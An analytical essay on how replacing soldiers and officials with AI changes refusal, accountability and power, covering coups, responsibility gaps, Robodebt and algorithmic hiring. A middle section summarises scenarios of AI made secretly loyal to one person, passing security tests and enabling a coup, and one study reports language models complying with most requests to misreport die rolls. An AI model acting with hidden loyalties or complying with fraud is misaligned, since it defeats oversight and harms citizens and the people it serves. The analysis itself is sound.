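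Now replace the second soldier with a machine that always obeys. The first soldier refuses, but the third is waiting for two refusals and sees only one. Nobody else refuses. More generally, if a ruler replaces *k* of the *N* soldiers at random, the average number of refusals is

(*N* − *k*) / (*k* + 1).

With 100 soldiers and 10 machines, this is 90 / 11, or about 8. Real armies are less fragile, because many soldiers may be ready to refuse at about the same point. But the example shows that a ruler could prevent a mutiny by replacing far less than the whole army.

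### Officials who delay, leak or bend the rules

Most government work involves no shooting, and officials can obstruct it quietly. If a minister wants a journalist investigated, a tax inspector can delay the case until the minister loses office. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings or more from a house carried the death penalty, so juries sometimes valued stolen goods at 39 shillings even when they were worth more.

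Leaks can save lives. In September 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German official in Copenhagen, told Danish politicians that the Nazis were about to deport Denmark's Jews. More than 7,000 escaped to Sweden, and the Germans caught fewer than 500.

An open refusal can matter even when someone else carries out the order. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line dismissed Cox that night. But the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August. An AI in the attorney general's place could have dismissed Cox without a resignation to alert the public.

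Discretion has also allowed injustice. For decades, registrars in the American South used their discretion in grading literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. A machine that applied one rule to everybody would have prevented that abuse, but it would also remove a jury's freedom to be lenient and a tax inspector's freedom to work slowly. How automating an office affects liberty therefore depends on how its staff used their discretion.

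### How an AI-enabled coup might work

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed modern version of Arendt's worry. It examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. It assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategy, persuasion, hacking and other skills useful for taking power, and robots that could fully replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 the paper described such technology as far beyond existing systems, though many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

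The argument starts with AI replacing personnel. Armies adopt autonomous weapons because they fear falling behind a rival, and governments automate offices to save money or improve services. This need not be part of any plot at first, but every person replaced is someone whose help a future plotter would have needed.

Next, the machines come to obey one leader. Forethought expects strong pressure to make military and government systems follow the law, but sees several ways this pressure could fail. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want weapons that obey him. In one scenario, engineers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, although nobody designed them for a coup.

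AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company might replace its engineers with AI systems that obey him, then tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could do the same to its successor. Eventually the company might sell the army robots that passed every security test and still answered to him. Forethought noted that researchers had already trained models to conceal their aims, but that in 2025 this deception was basic and easy to detect.

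The last factor is exclusive access to the best AI systems. Rising costs or a government takeover could leave very few organisations developing advanced AI, and a few executives or officials within them might keep the strongest models for themselves. Forethought estimated that by 2030 a company could probably run millions or billions of copies of an AI system, if it used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. A leader could use these copies to plan a coup, break into other people's military systems or design weapons, without relying on human engineers who might warn the public.

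These developments lead to four routes to a military coup:

1. A leader openly orders machines that put his commands first to seize power.
2. Someone outside the chain of command uses machines that are secretly loyal to him.
3. A group with superior hacking skills disables some of the army's machines and takes control of others.
4. A group builds its own robot force quickly and in secret.

Only the first three need an army that has already automated much of its fighting, and none needs complete automation. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

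The routes also differ in who gains. In the first, a president may keep the power he already had, without the people who restrained it. In the second, power might pass from an elected government to a company executive. If the machines had hidden aims, they might later take over from the coup's leader.

Scenarios like these show how a coup could happen, but they are weak evidence of how likely one is. Their starting point is well supported, since plotters have always needed helpers, and Moscow shows what happens when too few cooperate. The later steps depend on technology that did not exist when Forethought wrote and on institutions failing to notice or stop a dangerous design. A reader could accept Arendt's exception and still think most armies would avoid putting so many weapons under one person's control.

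Forethought also describes a slower danger that requires no robot army. A head of state might replace officials with obedient AI systems and use cheap AI labour to enforce old laws selectively against opponents. If taxes on AI companies funded the government, he would depend less on the prosperity of ordinary citizens, like the rulers of some oil-rich countries. Citizens who lost influence this way would find it harder to resist him, even if nobody had intended the loss.

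### Mechanics, suppliers and rivals

Robots need people to build, program and repair them, so a ruler who uses them might only replace one group of helpers with another. Berkowitz agreed that this applies to drones, but argued that programmers and electricians can justify their work to themselves far more easily than people who arrest and kill dissenters.

Mechanics are also a weaker check than soldiers because their refusal takes longer to have an effect. A soldier who refuses to fire may save the person in front of him, while a drone can keep flying for weeks after its mechanics go on strike. A software supplier might be able to act faster if its software needs frequent updates or a connection to the supplier's computers. If robots could eventually do the repairs, as Forethought assumes, the mechanics' influence would disappear too.

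Rivals might be a stronger check. If opposition parties, courts, other companies and foreign governments all had AI systems as good as the plotters', they could detect hidden loyalties or block a cyber attack. Forethought agrees that widely shared capabilities would make a takeover hard, and recommends that armies buy from several independent developers, but it worries that access will become concentrated. Much of the danger depends on whether that happens, which is still an open question.

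But a balance among a few well-armed groups is a different restraint from dependence on thousands of people. Two generals with equal drone fleets might deter each other from a coup, or they might fight, and in either case neither would have to care what soldiers or citizens thought.

### How often people refuse

Enough people have often obeyed orders for an atrocity to be carried out. *Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, describes a German police battalion whose commander, Wilhelm Trapp, received orders in July 1942 to kill the Jews of Józefów, a village in Poland. Trapp offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of the nearly 500 men accepted at first. More dropped out during the day, but the battalion still shot about 1,500 people.

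If refusal is this rare, replacing the policemen with machines would have deprived almost nobody of a protector. La Boétie's account of the chain of people who serve a tyrant also suggests that refusal is rare, because he thought most of them stayed loyal for money and position.

The need for soldiers' cooperation seems to limit rulers most when soldiers doubt who is entitled to command them, or when they would have to shoot people they see as their own. Both conditions held in Moscow, where two presidents and a committee claimed authority and the crowd was full of fellow citizens. Neither condition protected the Jews of Józefów. Robot soldiers might therefore make more difference to a coup, whose leaders have a weak claim to obedience, than to the persecution of a minority that human soldiers already despise.

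### Machines that refuse

Engineers could design AI systems to refuse some orders, as the people they replace could. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have argued for "law-following AI", meaning AI agents designed to refuse seriously illegal actions even when their users order them. Forethought recommends a similar approach, which includes training military AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

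Such machines could be more dependable than people. A robot need not fear prison, as General Xu had reason to, and its decision need not depend on what other robots do. In Granovetter's example, a robot could be the first to refuse, making the human soldiers more willing to refuse too.

Replacing soldiers with robots that run the same software would also make it more likely that nobody refuses an order. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of 1,000 soldiers independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to fire on a crowd. About 100 will refuse, and the chance that fewer than 50 do is tiny. If 1,000 robots run the same software in the same circumstances, there might instead be a 10 per cent chance that they all refuse and a 90 per cent chance that none does. The average number of refusals is 100 in both cases, but some resistance is almost certain only with the soldiers.

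The law may also be unclear when it matters most, such as in a constitutional crisis where a president and a court each insist that the other is acting illegally. Forethought considers letting a committee interpret the rules for the machines, but points out that a committee that every machine obeyed could stage its own coup. If the machines interpreted the rules themselves, a plotter might find a loophole. Existing military systems avoid the problem by following instructions and leaving their operators to judge what is legal.

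A law-following machine would not have behaved like the people in the historical cases either. The Leipzig march was unauthorised, so a machine that enforced East German law might have broken it up. In Beijing the government had declared martial law, which the machine might also have enforced. The law would have given it a strong reason to refuse orders only in Moscow, where the plotters' right to rule was doubtful. Legal rules protect an existing constitution against a coup better than they protect people living under a repressive constitution.

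Forethought also proposes keeping people in the chain of command. Junior officers could each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general could use a large force only through human subordinates. Or large operations could require approval from several senior officials, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Both arrangements would slow an army down, so commanders may resist them if they expect to fight a faster enemy.

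### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute in the United States tested whether an AI supplier could refuse certain uses of its models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Negotiations over further use broke down because Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts.

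Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated basic rights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military should make operational decisions, but said the company's exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The Pentagon argued that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Government lawyers added that the restrictions might disable military systems during operations.

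Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation in March and said the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In August she struck down the designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's views.

Hegseth had made a parallel designation under a different law, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse wrote that the full court would probably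 grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The majority's worry would apply even more strongly to a weapon that judged whether its orders were legal. Commanders want to know before a battle that their equipment will work, but a machine that can stop a coup must sometimes refuse its commander's orders. A government could reduce this conflict by publicly agreeing in advance which orders its machines will reject.

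The case of Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that a supplier can withhold its cooperation before any soldier receives an order. But the government can look for another supplier, and the refusal depends on a few executives, who are much easier to pressure than thousands of soldiers. Anthropic did not justify its position on weapons as a defence against coups, and the Pentagon was not accused of planning one.

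## Who answers for a decision that was delegated

Refusals restrain powerful people before they act, while courts, parliaments and newspapers mostly restrain them afterwards, by demanding reasons and sometimes imposing punishment. A minister who expects to defend a policy at a public inquiry has a motive to check that it is legal, but less of one if she can blame a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account when something goes wrong, and that responsibility is harder to assign in more complex systems. If delegating a decision to a machine means that nobody has to answer for it, the people who delegated it have gained power, even if the machine decides as they would have.

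### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument that learning machines have this effect. He began with the principle that people are responsible only for what they could control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice. This leads to the usual rule that an operator who uses a machine as the manual describes is responsible for the results, while the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

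Sometimes neither of them had control. In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm and is lost. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss.

Matthias thought learning machines would make such cases common. Suppose the vehicle steers itself and remembers which kinds of ground were hard to cross. If it falls into a hole, the operator gave no bad command and the programmer's method may have been sound, because the vehicle was relying on experience it had gathered on Mars. His argument has three steps:

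1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Some machines change their own rules as they work, so neither their makers nor their operators can foresee or control everything they do.
3. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.

The second step depends on how engineers build such machines. In a conventional program, someone can find the faulty line and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so engineers have to infer from tests what it will do. With reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, sometimes while it is already in use. An office lift that learns this way may have to try bad ways of serving the floors to find good ones. Matthias imagined one that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and makes him miss an important meeting.

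The first step is weaker, because it is unclear how precisely people must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. The lift's manufacturer couldn't have known that this executive would miss this meeting, but it could have known that some passengers would wait too long. Matthias dismissed such statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. But people often blame one another for taking statistical risks. They blame a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian, even though he didn't know beforehand whom he would hit or whether he would hit anyone.

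Matthias conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but called this "a different point". That point matters more for an argument about power, because somebody controlled the decision to sell the lift.

He also treated moral and legal responsibility together, although the law can make someone pay without blaming them. Many countries require manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products even if nobody was careless. Compensation helps the victim, but it restrains a rich company only if paying costs more than fixing the product.

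### A weapon that kills prisoners

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI system, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asked who should be tried when the AI system made the decision.

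The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people, and a system that learns can make choices they didn't predict or encourage. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, just as an officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will miss. But Sparrow thought this comparison would fail once a weapon really chose its own targets, because the officer's orders would no longer determine whom it attacked. No one can punish the machine either, because punishment requires something that can suffer. A machine that could suffer would deserve the same concern as a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it in a soldier's place.

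Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can answer for each death, because otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin. He concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because either nobody would answer for the deaths or an officer would take the blame for something he could not control.

This argument does not apply to every machine that picks a target. Sparrow thought that cruise missiles and torpedoes raised no new problem of responsibility, because the people who launch them remain responsible. The gap in responsibility appears only when a machine acts for reasons of its own, and a homing torpedo that steers towards the loudest ship does much less than that.

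He compared these future weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully and too young to be responsible themselves. But in 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting. The judges did not have to show that he controlled what each child did, because using children as soldiers was itself the crime. A law could likewise make it a crime to use an uncontrollable weapon.

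### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the robots do. This meets much of Sparrow's worry about unfairness, since a general who signs knows what he is risking and has good reason to insist on thorough tests. But the agreement restrains him only if someone can enforce it, and people of high standing are often the hardest to prosecute.

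Several people can also share responsibility. An engineer may have skipped a test, an official may have ignored her warning, and a commander may have sent the weapon into a crowded town. Each of them controlled their own mistake, even though none controlled the weapon. Sharing works well for compensation, because a court can divide the amount owed among them, but less well for blame, because each can blame the other two.

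Machines will still sometimes do harm even when everyone took proper care. The same is true of trains and medicines, and societies deal with that harm through insurance and public funds. It becomes a serious problem of power if it is frequent, or if organisations can easily pass off carelessness as bad luck.

### Rule by nobody

Organisations created the same difficulty long before machines could learn. In *Reflections on Violence*, Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody". A citizen with a complaint meets an official following a procedure that a committee drafted on another office's instructions. Arendt thought this could be the most tyrannical form of rule, because nobody is left to answer for what is done. If she was right, the responsibility gap is not new, and a government that replaces its officials with AI may be exchanging one kind of unaccountable rule for another.

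Arendt did not think that working in a bureaucracy excused anyone. In 1961 she attended the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps and presented himself as a small cog in a large machine. She replied that a trial turns a cog back into a human being, and the court can ask him why he became a cog.

A judge can put a clerk under oath and ask what he knew, whom he told and why he carried on. When software replaces the clerk, there are fewer people to question. The records may be better, though, because clerks can forget things or protect their colleagues, and a log of every decision avoids both problems. An automated office could therefore be easier to investigate than a human one, but only if its managers keep the logs and let outsiders read them.

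### The nearest person takes the blame

When an automated system fails, people sometimes blame a person who had little control over it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the front part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

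One of her examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had seldom practised. They made serious mistakes, and many accounts of the crash focused more on those mistakes than on the cockpit design that had left them so unprepared.

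In March 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever the software was driving, and had recently cut the crew from two employees to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

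Vasquez was the only person convicted of a crime. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have braked in time. But her employer had assigned her to watch a machine that hardly ever needed her to intervene, a job that people are known to do badly.

Experiments suggest that people tend to blame the human more than the AI when both contribute to a harm. One study in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) swapped the roles of a person and an AI system to compare how people judged each for the same contribution to a harm. When the human had a medium degree of agency, participants rated the human's blame at about 94 on average and the AI's at about 25.

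If this result holds more widely, blaming the computer may do little to protect the person operating it, but much more to protect the executives who bought it. A moral crumple zone is even more useful to those executives than a responsibility gap, because the public sees someone punished and may stop asking questions.

### Vague instructions and dishonest machines

Delegation can also change what people ask for. To get a human assistant to falsify a figure, a manager has to ask for it explicitly. If she tells an AI system to maximise profit and it falsifies the figure, she can later claim that she never imagined it would cheat.

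Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

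| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Said what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

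In a second study of 801 people, those in the three delegation groups could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

The 15 per cent figure needs care because the researchers counted participants as honest only if they chose the maximum-accuracy setting, one of seven on the dial. Someone who turned the dial at random would have chosen it about 14 per cent of the time. Some participants may also have wanted a compromise without thinking of it as cheating. But the main results held when the researchers measured how high the reported rolls were, and when they changed the labels on the dial. People therefore asked for more dishonest results when they could avoid spelling them out.

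In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. One participant, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the machine to do the right thing and added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". About a quarter of the instructions were dishonest by the writers' own account. The study found no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

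Human and AI agents responded very differently to the instructions. The researchers gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who could earn up to 50 cents for matching what the writer wanted. They later tested three more language models. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98 per cent. About half the human agents refused and reported honestly, although this cost them money.

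A fourth study replaced the die task with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 per cent of it to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85 per cent of their income and machines to declare 83 per cent, a small but statistically reliable difference. Across both tasks, Köbis and colleagues estimated that human agents complied with about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat fully, and machines with about 60 to 95 per cent.

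Warnings reduced the machines' compliance. The most effective one, added to the end of the user's own instructions, told the model that it was not permitted to misreport the die under any circumstances. General reminders about fairness did much less for most of the models. Specific warnings are hard to rely on in practice, because a user who wants to cheat will not add one and a company cannot write one for every possible fraud. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

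The stakes were also tiny. Someone who cheated as much as possible gained 25 cents and risked nothing, whereas a real accountant might gain thousands but could go to prison. We therefore can't use the experiments to estimate how many people would use AI to commit fraud. They are better evidence of how the ways of delegating compare, because the stakes were the same in each. Researchers have also found links between cheating in die-roll tasks and real behaviour such as travelling without a ticket.

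Delegation to people can have similar effects. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment, by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people who had to share money through a human agent tended to choose the agents who gave away the least. In the paper's own experiment, delegating to machines made people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. So delegation does not always make people behave worse, and the kind of task seems to matter.

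Replacing employees with machines can remove both a check on wrongdoing and a witness to it. An employee who refuses to falsify an account may stop the fraud, and she can also testify that she was asked to commit it. If a manager sets a goal and a machine finds a fraudulent way to meet it, the only record of the manager's part may be an instruction to increase profit.

### Robodebt

The Australian government automated decisions in its Robodebt scheme and then avoided answering for them for years. The scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran in several versions until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays social security benefits. The government later set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, under the former judge Catherine Holmes. In her report, Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal"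 (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, because their payment depended on what they earned in it. The tax office had only annual figures. As Information Age explains, the scheme divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported. If the two did not match, it raised a debt.

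The average is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year. For example, a benefit might pay $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $6,500. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Her annual earnings are $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. On that income, her benefit would have been only $75 a fortnight. The scheme would calculate that she had been overpaid $425 in each of the 13 fortnights and send her a bill for $5,525 that she does not owe.

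Officials had used averaging before, but on a much smaller scale. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand and could ask employers for missing details. From 2016 an online system took over most of this work, and by the end of that year the department was sending out about 20,000 letters a week. According to BTW Media, recipients now had to enter old pay details themselves or get records from former employers. If they did not, the system could use the average. This shifted the burden of proof about the debt from the department to the recipient.

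Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. In 2021, a Federal Court judge approving a settlement with the victims put the number of people with debts based on averaging at about 433,000. Those debts came to at least $1.7 billion, of which the government had collected about $750 million. Some people took out loans to pay. The Commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

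### What officials and ministers knew

Matthias's argument does not fit Robodebt, because several people in government foresaw the problem. In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers told the Department of Social Services that income averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, according to LSJ, a law journal. The Commission found no evidence that the department designing the scheme received this advice at the time. But in February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document stating that the law might need to change. The proposal later sent to cabinet did not mention income averaging or any legal obstacle, and the Commission found it misleading.

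The report's preface, reproduced in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also criticises the bodies that should have acted as a check, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, as ineffective. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases. But the tribunal did not routinely publish these first-stage rulings, so the department could cancel one person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income.

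The scheme ended after the government conceded in a Federal Court case in November 2019 that one such debt was unlawful. According to APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, the government then reduced to zero all debts based on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June 2020.

Consequences for individuals came more slowly. The New Daily's *'Gross betrayal'* (2023) reported that Holmes had recommended civil and criminal proceedings against people she named in a sealed chapter, and had sent parts of her report to four bodies, including the federal police. One of the four, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), published its report on six of the people more than six years after the scheme ended.

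Leaving office could also help an official avoid discipline. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended changing the law to make clear that the public service commissioner could investigate former agency heads. In its response, the Australian Government said that ministers of the former government bore ultimate responsibility. Labor, by then in power, was talking about its opponents, but the documents support its claim. Many people were responsible, and for more than four years nobody held them to account.

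### What automation added, and what AI might add

Much of the harm did not depend on computers. Staff could have divided by 26 by hand, and officials could have hidden legal advice without automation. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who said that Robodebt was not technically an AI system and that the report's key message was basically that "there should have been a human in the loop". But a person who has to apply a bad rule is not much of a safeguard. The 2015 pilot relied on staff, and later versions brought more of them back, while the unlawful averaging continued.

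Automation did make the scheme far larger. At 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed about 26 years to reach 526,000 people. It also let the department accuse someone with little effort and left that person to look for payslips, which might take days. When officials had to look for the payslips themselves, that work limited how many people they could pursue.

An AI system that could read bank statements and payslips might have avoided the basic mistake, because it could have detected that the woman in the example had earned nothing while she was on benefits. A government that wanted accurate results could have used such a system to send fewer wrong bills.

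But Robodebt's crudeness also made it easier to defeat. Anyone could understand the formula, and because it was the same for everyone, conceding one case undermined all the others. A learned model might estimate each person's debt from hundreds of details and be wrong for different reasons each time, so one person's victory in court would be little evidence that anybody else's debt was wrong. The Royal Commission recommended making the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. That would have been enough for Robodebt, whose formula was one line of arithmetic, but experts would learn very little from a list of a neural network's weights, as Matthias warned.

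Officials could then say more plausibly that they had not known which debts were wrong, but they could still estimate how many were. If staff check 500 randomly chosen debts by hand and find that 150 (30 per cent) are false, the true rate is very likely between 26 and 34 per cent, however obscure the model is. An official who sees that result and keeps sending the bills knows that many of them are false, and one who never orders the check can be made to explain why.

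## Who gains power when decisions are delegated

An official who can send out false bills without explaining them has gained power over the people who receive them. The firm that supplied the software may have gained some too. But a recipient with her own AI system might contest a bill she would once have paid. Many writers think power goes to whoever controls the systems. Others expect it to stay about as widely spread as it is now, or to spread further, and a few think the systems themselves are gaining it.

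These views are easier to compare if we ask who can change a system's goal, who can stop it, and who benefits from it. On a taxi app, for example, the company can change the formula that assigns rides. A driver can log off, but the app keeps running. The company and the driver both earn money from each ride, but the company sets their shares. So the company has most of the power, even though nobody there chooses which driver collects which passenger.

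### Power over nature

The writer C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that technology does not give power to humanity as a whole. What people call man's power over nature, he wrote, is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. People with money can fly, but aeroplane owners can refuse to carry them, and Lewis remarked that paying someone to carry you does not make you strong. Passengers are also possible targets for other people's bombs. Contraception gives the living power over later generations, because they choose who will be born.

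Lewis argued that the owner of a technology holds power even if he is generous and doesn't abuse it, because he can give or withhold it. He also imagined a generation of planners who learned to shape the minds of everyone born after them. That generation would be the most powerful in history, and its descendants would be weaker than their ancestors because they would live with its choices. The engineers who train a widely used AI model are in a slightly similar position, though they can retrain the model next year.

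This argument shows that somebody gains power over others, but not how much. An airline's ability to refuse a passenger matters far less if twenty airlines fly the same route than if only one does.

### Automatic authorities

The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a more detailed case about AI in *Power and AI* (2022) and *Automatic Authorities* (2024). He uses "power" to mean the ability of some agents to shape other people's lives. Automatic authorities are automated systems that people use to exercise this power by determining what others may know, what they may have and what options are open to them. These systems do much of what worries Harari, but in Lazar's account the power belongs to the people who use them.

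Suppose a job site lists 50,000 vacancies and shows each user the 20 that its software ranks highest. The site's managers then change the software's goal from finding jobs that suit the user to finding jobs whose employers pay the highest fees. Users can still search the whole list, but thousands of them now apply for different jobs without knowing why.

Lazar thinks power can be acceptable, but that it needs a justification because it can limit people's freedom, place some people above others and take decisions away from the public. It must serve a good purpose, and the people who exercise it must have a right to do so and follow fair procedures, such as giving reasons and hearing appeals. Even if the job site ranked vacancies perfectly for every user, its managers would still have to explain why they should have so much influence over who works where.

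### A system without ambitions

Human subordinates want things for themselves. A finance director may want more money, her boss's job or a clear conscience, so her boss has to give her some of what she wants or risk losing her loyalty. An AI system with no ambitions would not ask for a share of the profits or defect to a competitor. It would not seize power for its own sake, but its lack of ambition would also make it a reliable tool for whoever sets its goals, including a ruler who wanted to replace soldiers and officials.

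The person who gains power when a company delegates decisions to AI need not be the one at the top. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that power struggles continue in companies that use AI agents, but the leverage moves to whoever controls an agent's objectives and permissions. He discusses a treasurer who may pay invoices but needs a department head's consent above $500. If an engineer sets an AI agent's limit at $5,000, department heads lose their veto over payments between those amounts, even though the written policy is the same.

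Shariff also points out that staff have always made up for the difference between a company's written rules and how it really works. An experienced treasurer would know that one department head approves everything and another hates surprises, but an agent with only the written rules would not. Shariff proposes a score to measure this difference but has not yet tested it on a real company.

Several parties may control the same agent. For example, a developer trains the model and limits what it will do, a bank gives it instructions, and a customer makes requests. The developer can limit a much larger organisation, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for certain purposes. So even if delegation gives power to an agent's controllers, they may fight over that power, and outsiders may find it hard to tell who has won.

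### One ranking in place of thousands of judgments

Control over a system matters more when many organisations rely on it. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can destroy every field if all the farmers plant the same crop.

Suppose 10,000 well-qualified people each apply to the same five employers. At each employer, a recruiter wrongly rejects 30 per cent of them, and the recruiters' mistakes are independent. The chance that all five reject the same person is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent, so around 24 people get no offer. Now suppose all five employers buy the same screening software, which wrongly rejects 20 per cent of applicants and gives each person the same result at every employer. Wrong rejections fall from 15,000 to 10,000,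 but the number of people who get no offer rises to 2,000, more than 80 times as many as before.

If the supplier served thousands of employers instead of five, one rule would replace thousands of separate judgments. The supplier's engineers could help or exclude a whole group by changing a single weight, and no other employer would be left who might hire the people they excluded.

The example exaggerates the difference, because human recruiters share prejudices. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2004 that American employers called back applicants with white-sounding names about 50 per cent more often than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. Buying AI systems from different suppliers may not restore independent judgment either. In 2023, Connor Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems for recognising text, images and speech, and found that all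 of them misjudged some of the same people.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's main result concerns the employers. In a simplified version of their model, two firms each hire one of three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. A recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 65 per cent of the time, and the shared software does so 75 per cent of the time. If either ranks someone else first, the other two candidates follow in random order. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

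| | The other firm uses its own recruiter | The other firm uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own recruiter | 45.4% | 41.7% |
| This firm uses the software | 51.7% | 43.8% |

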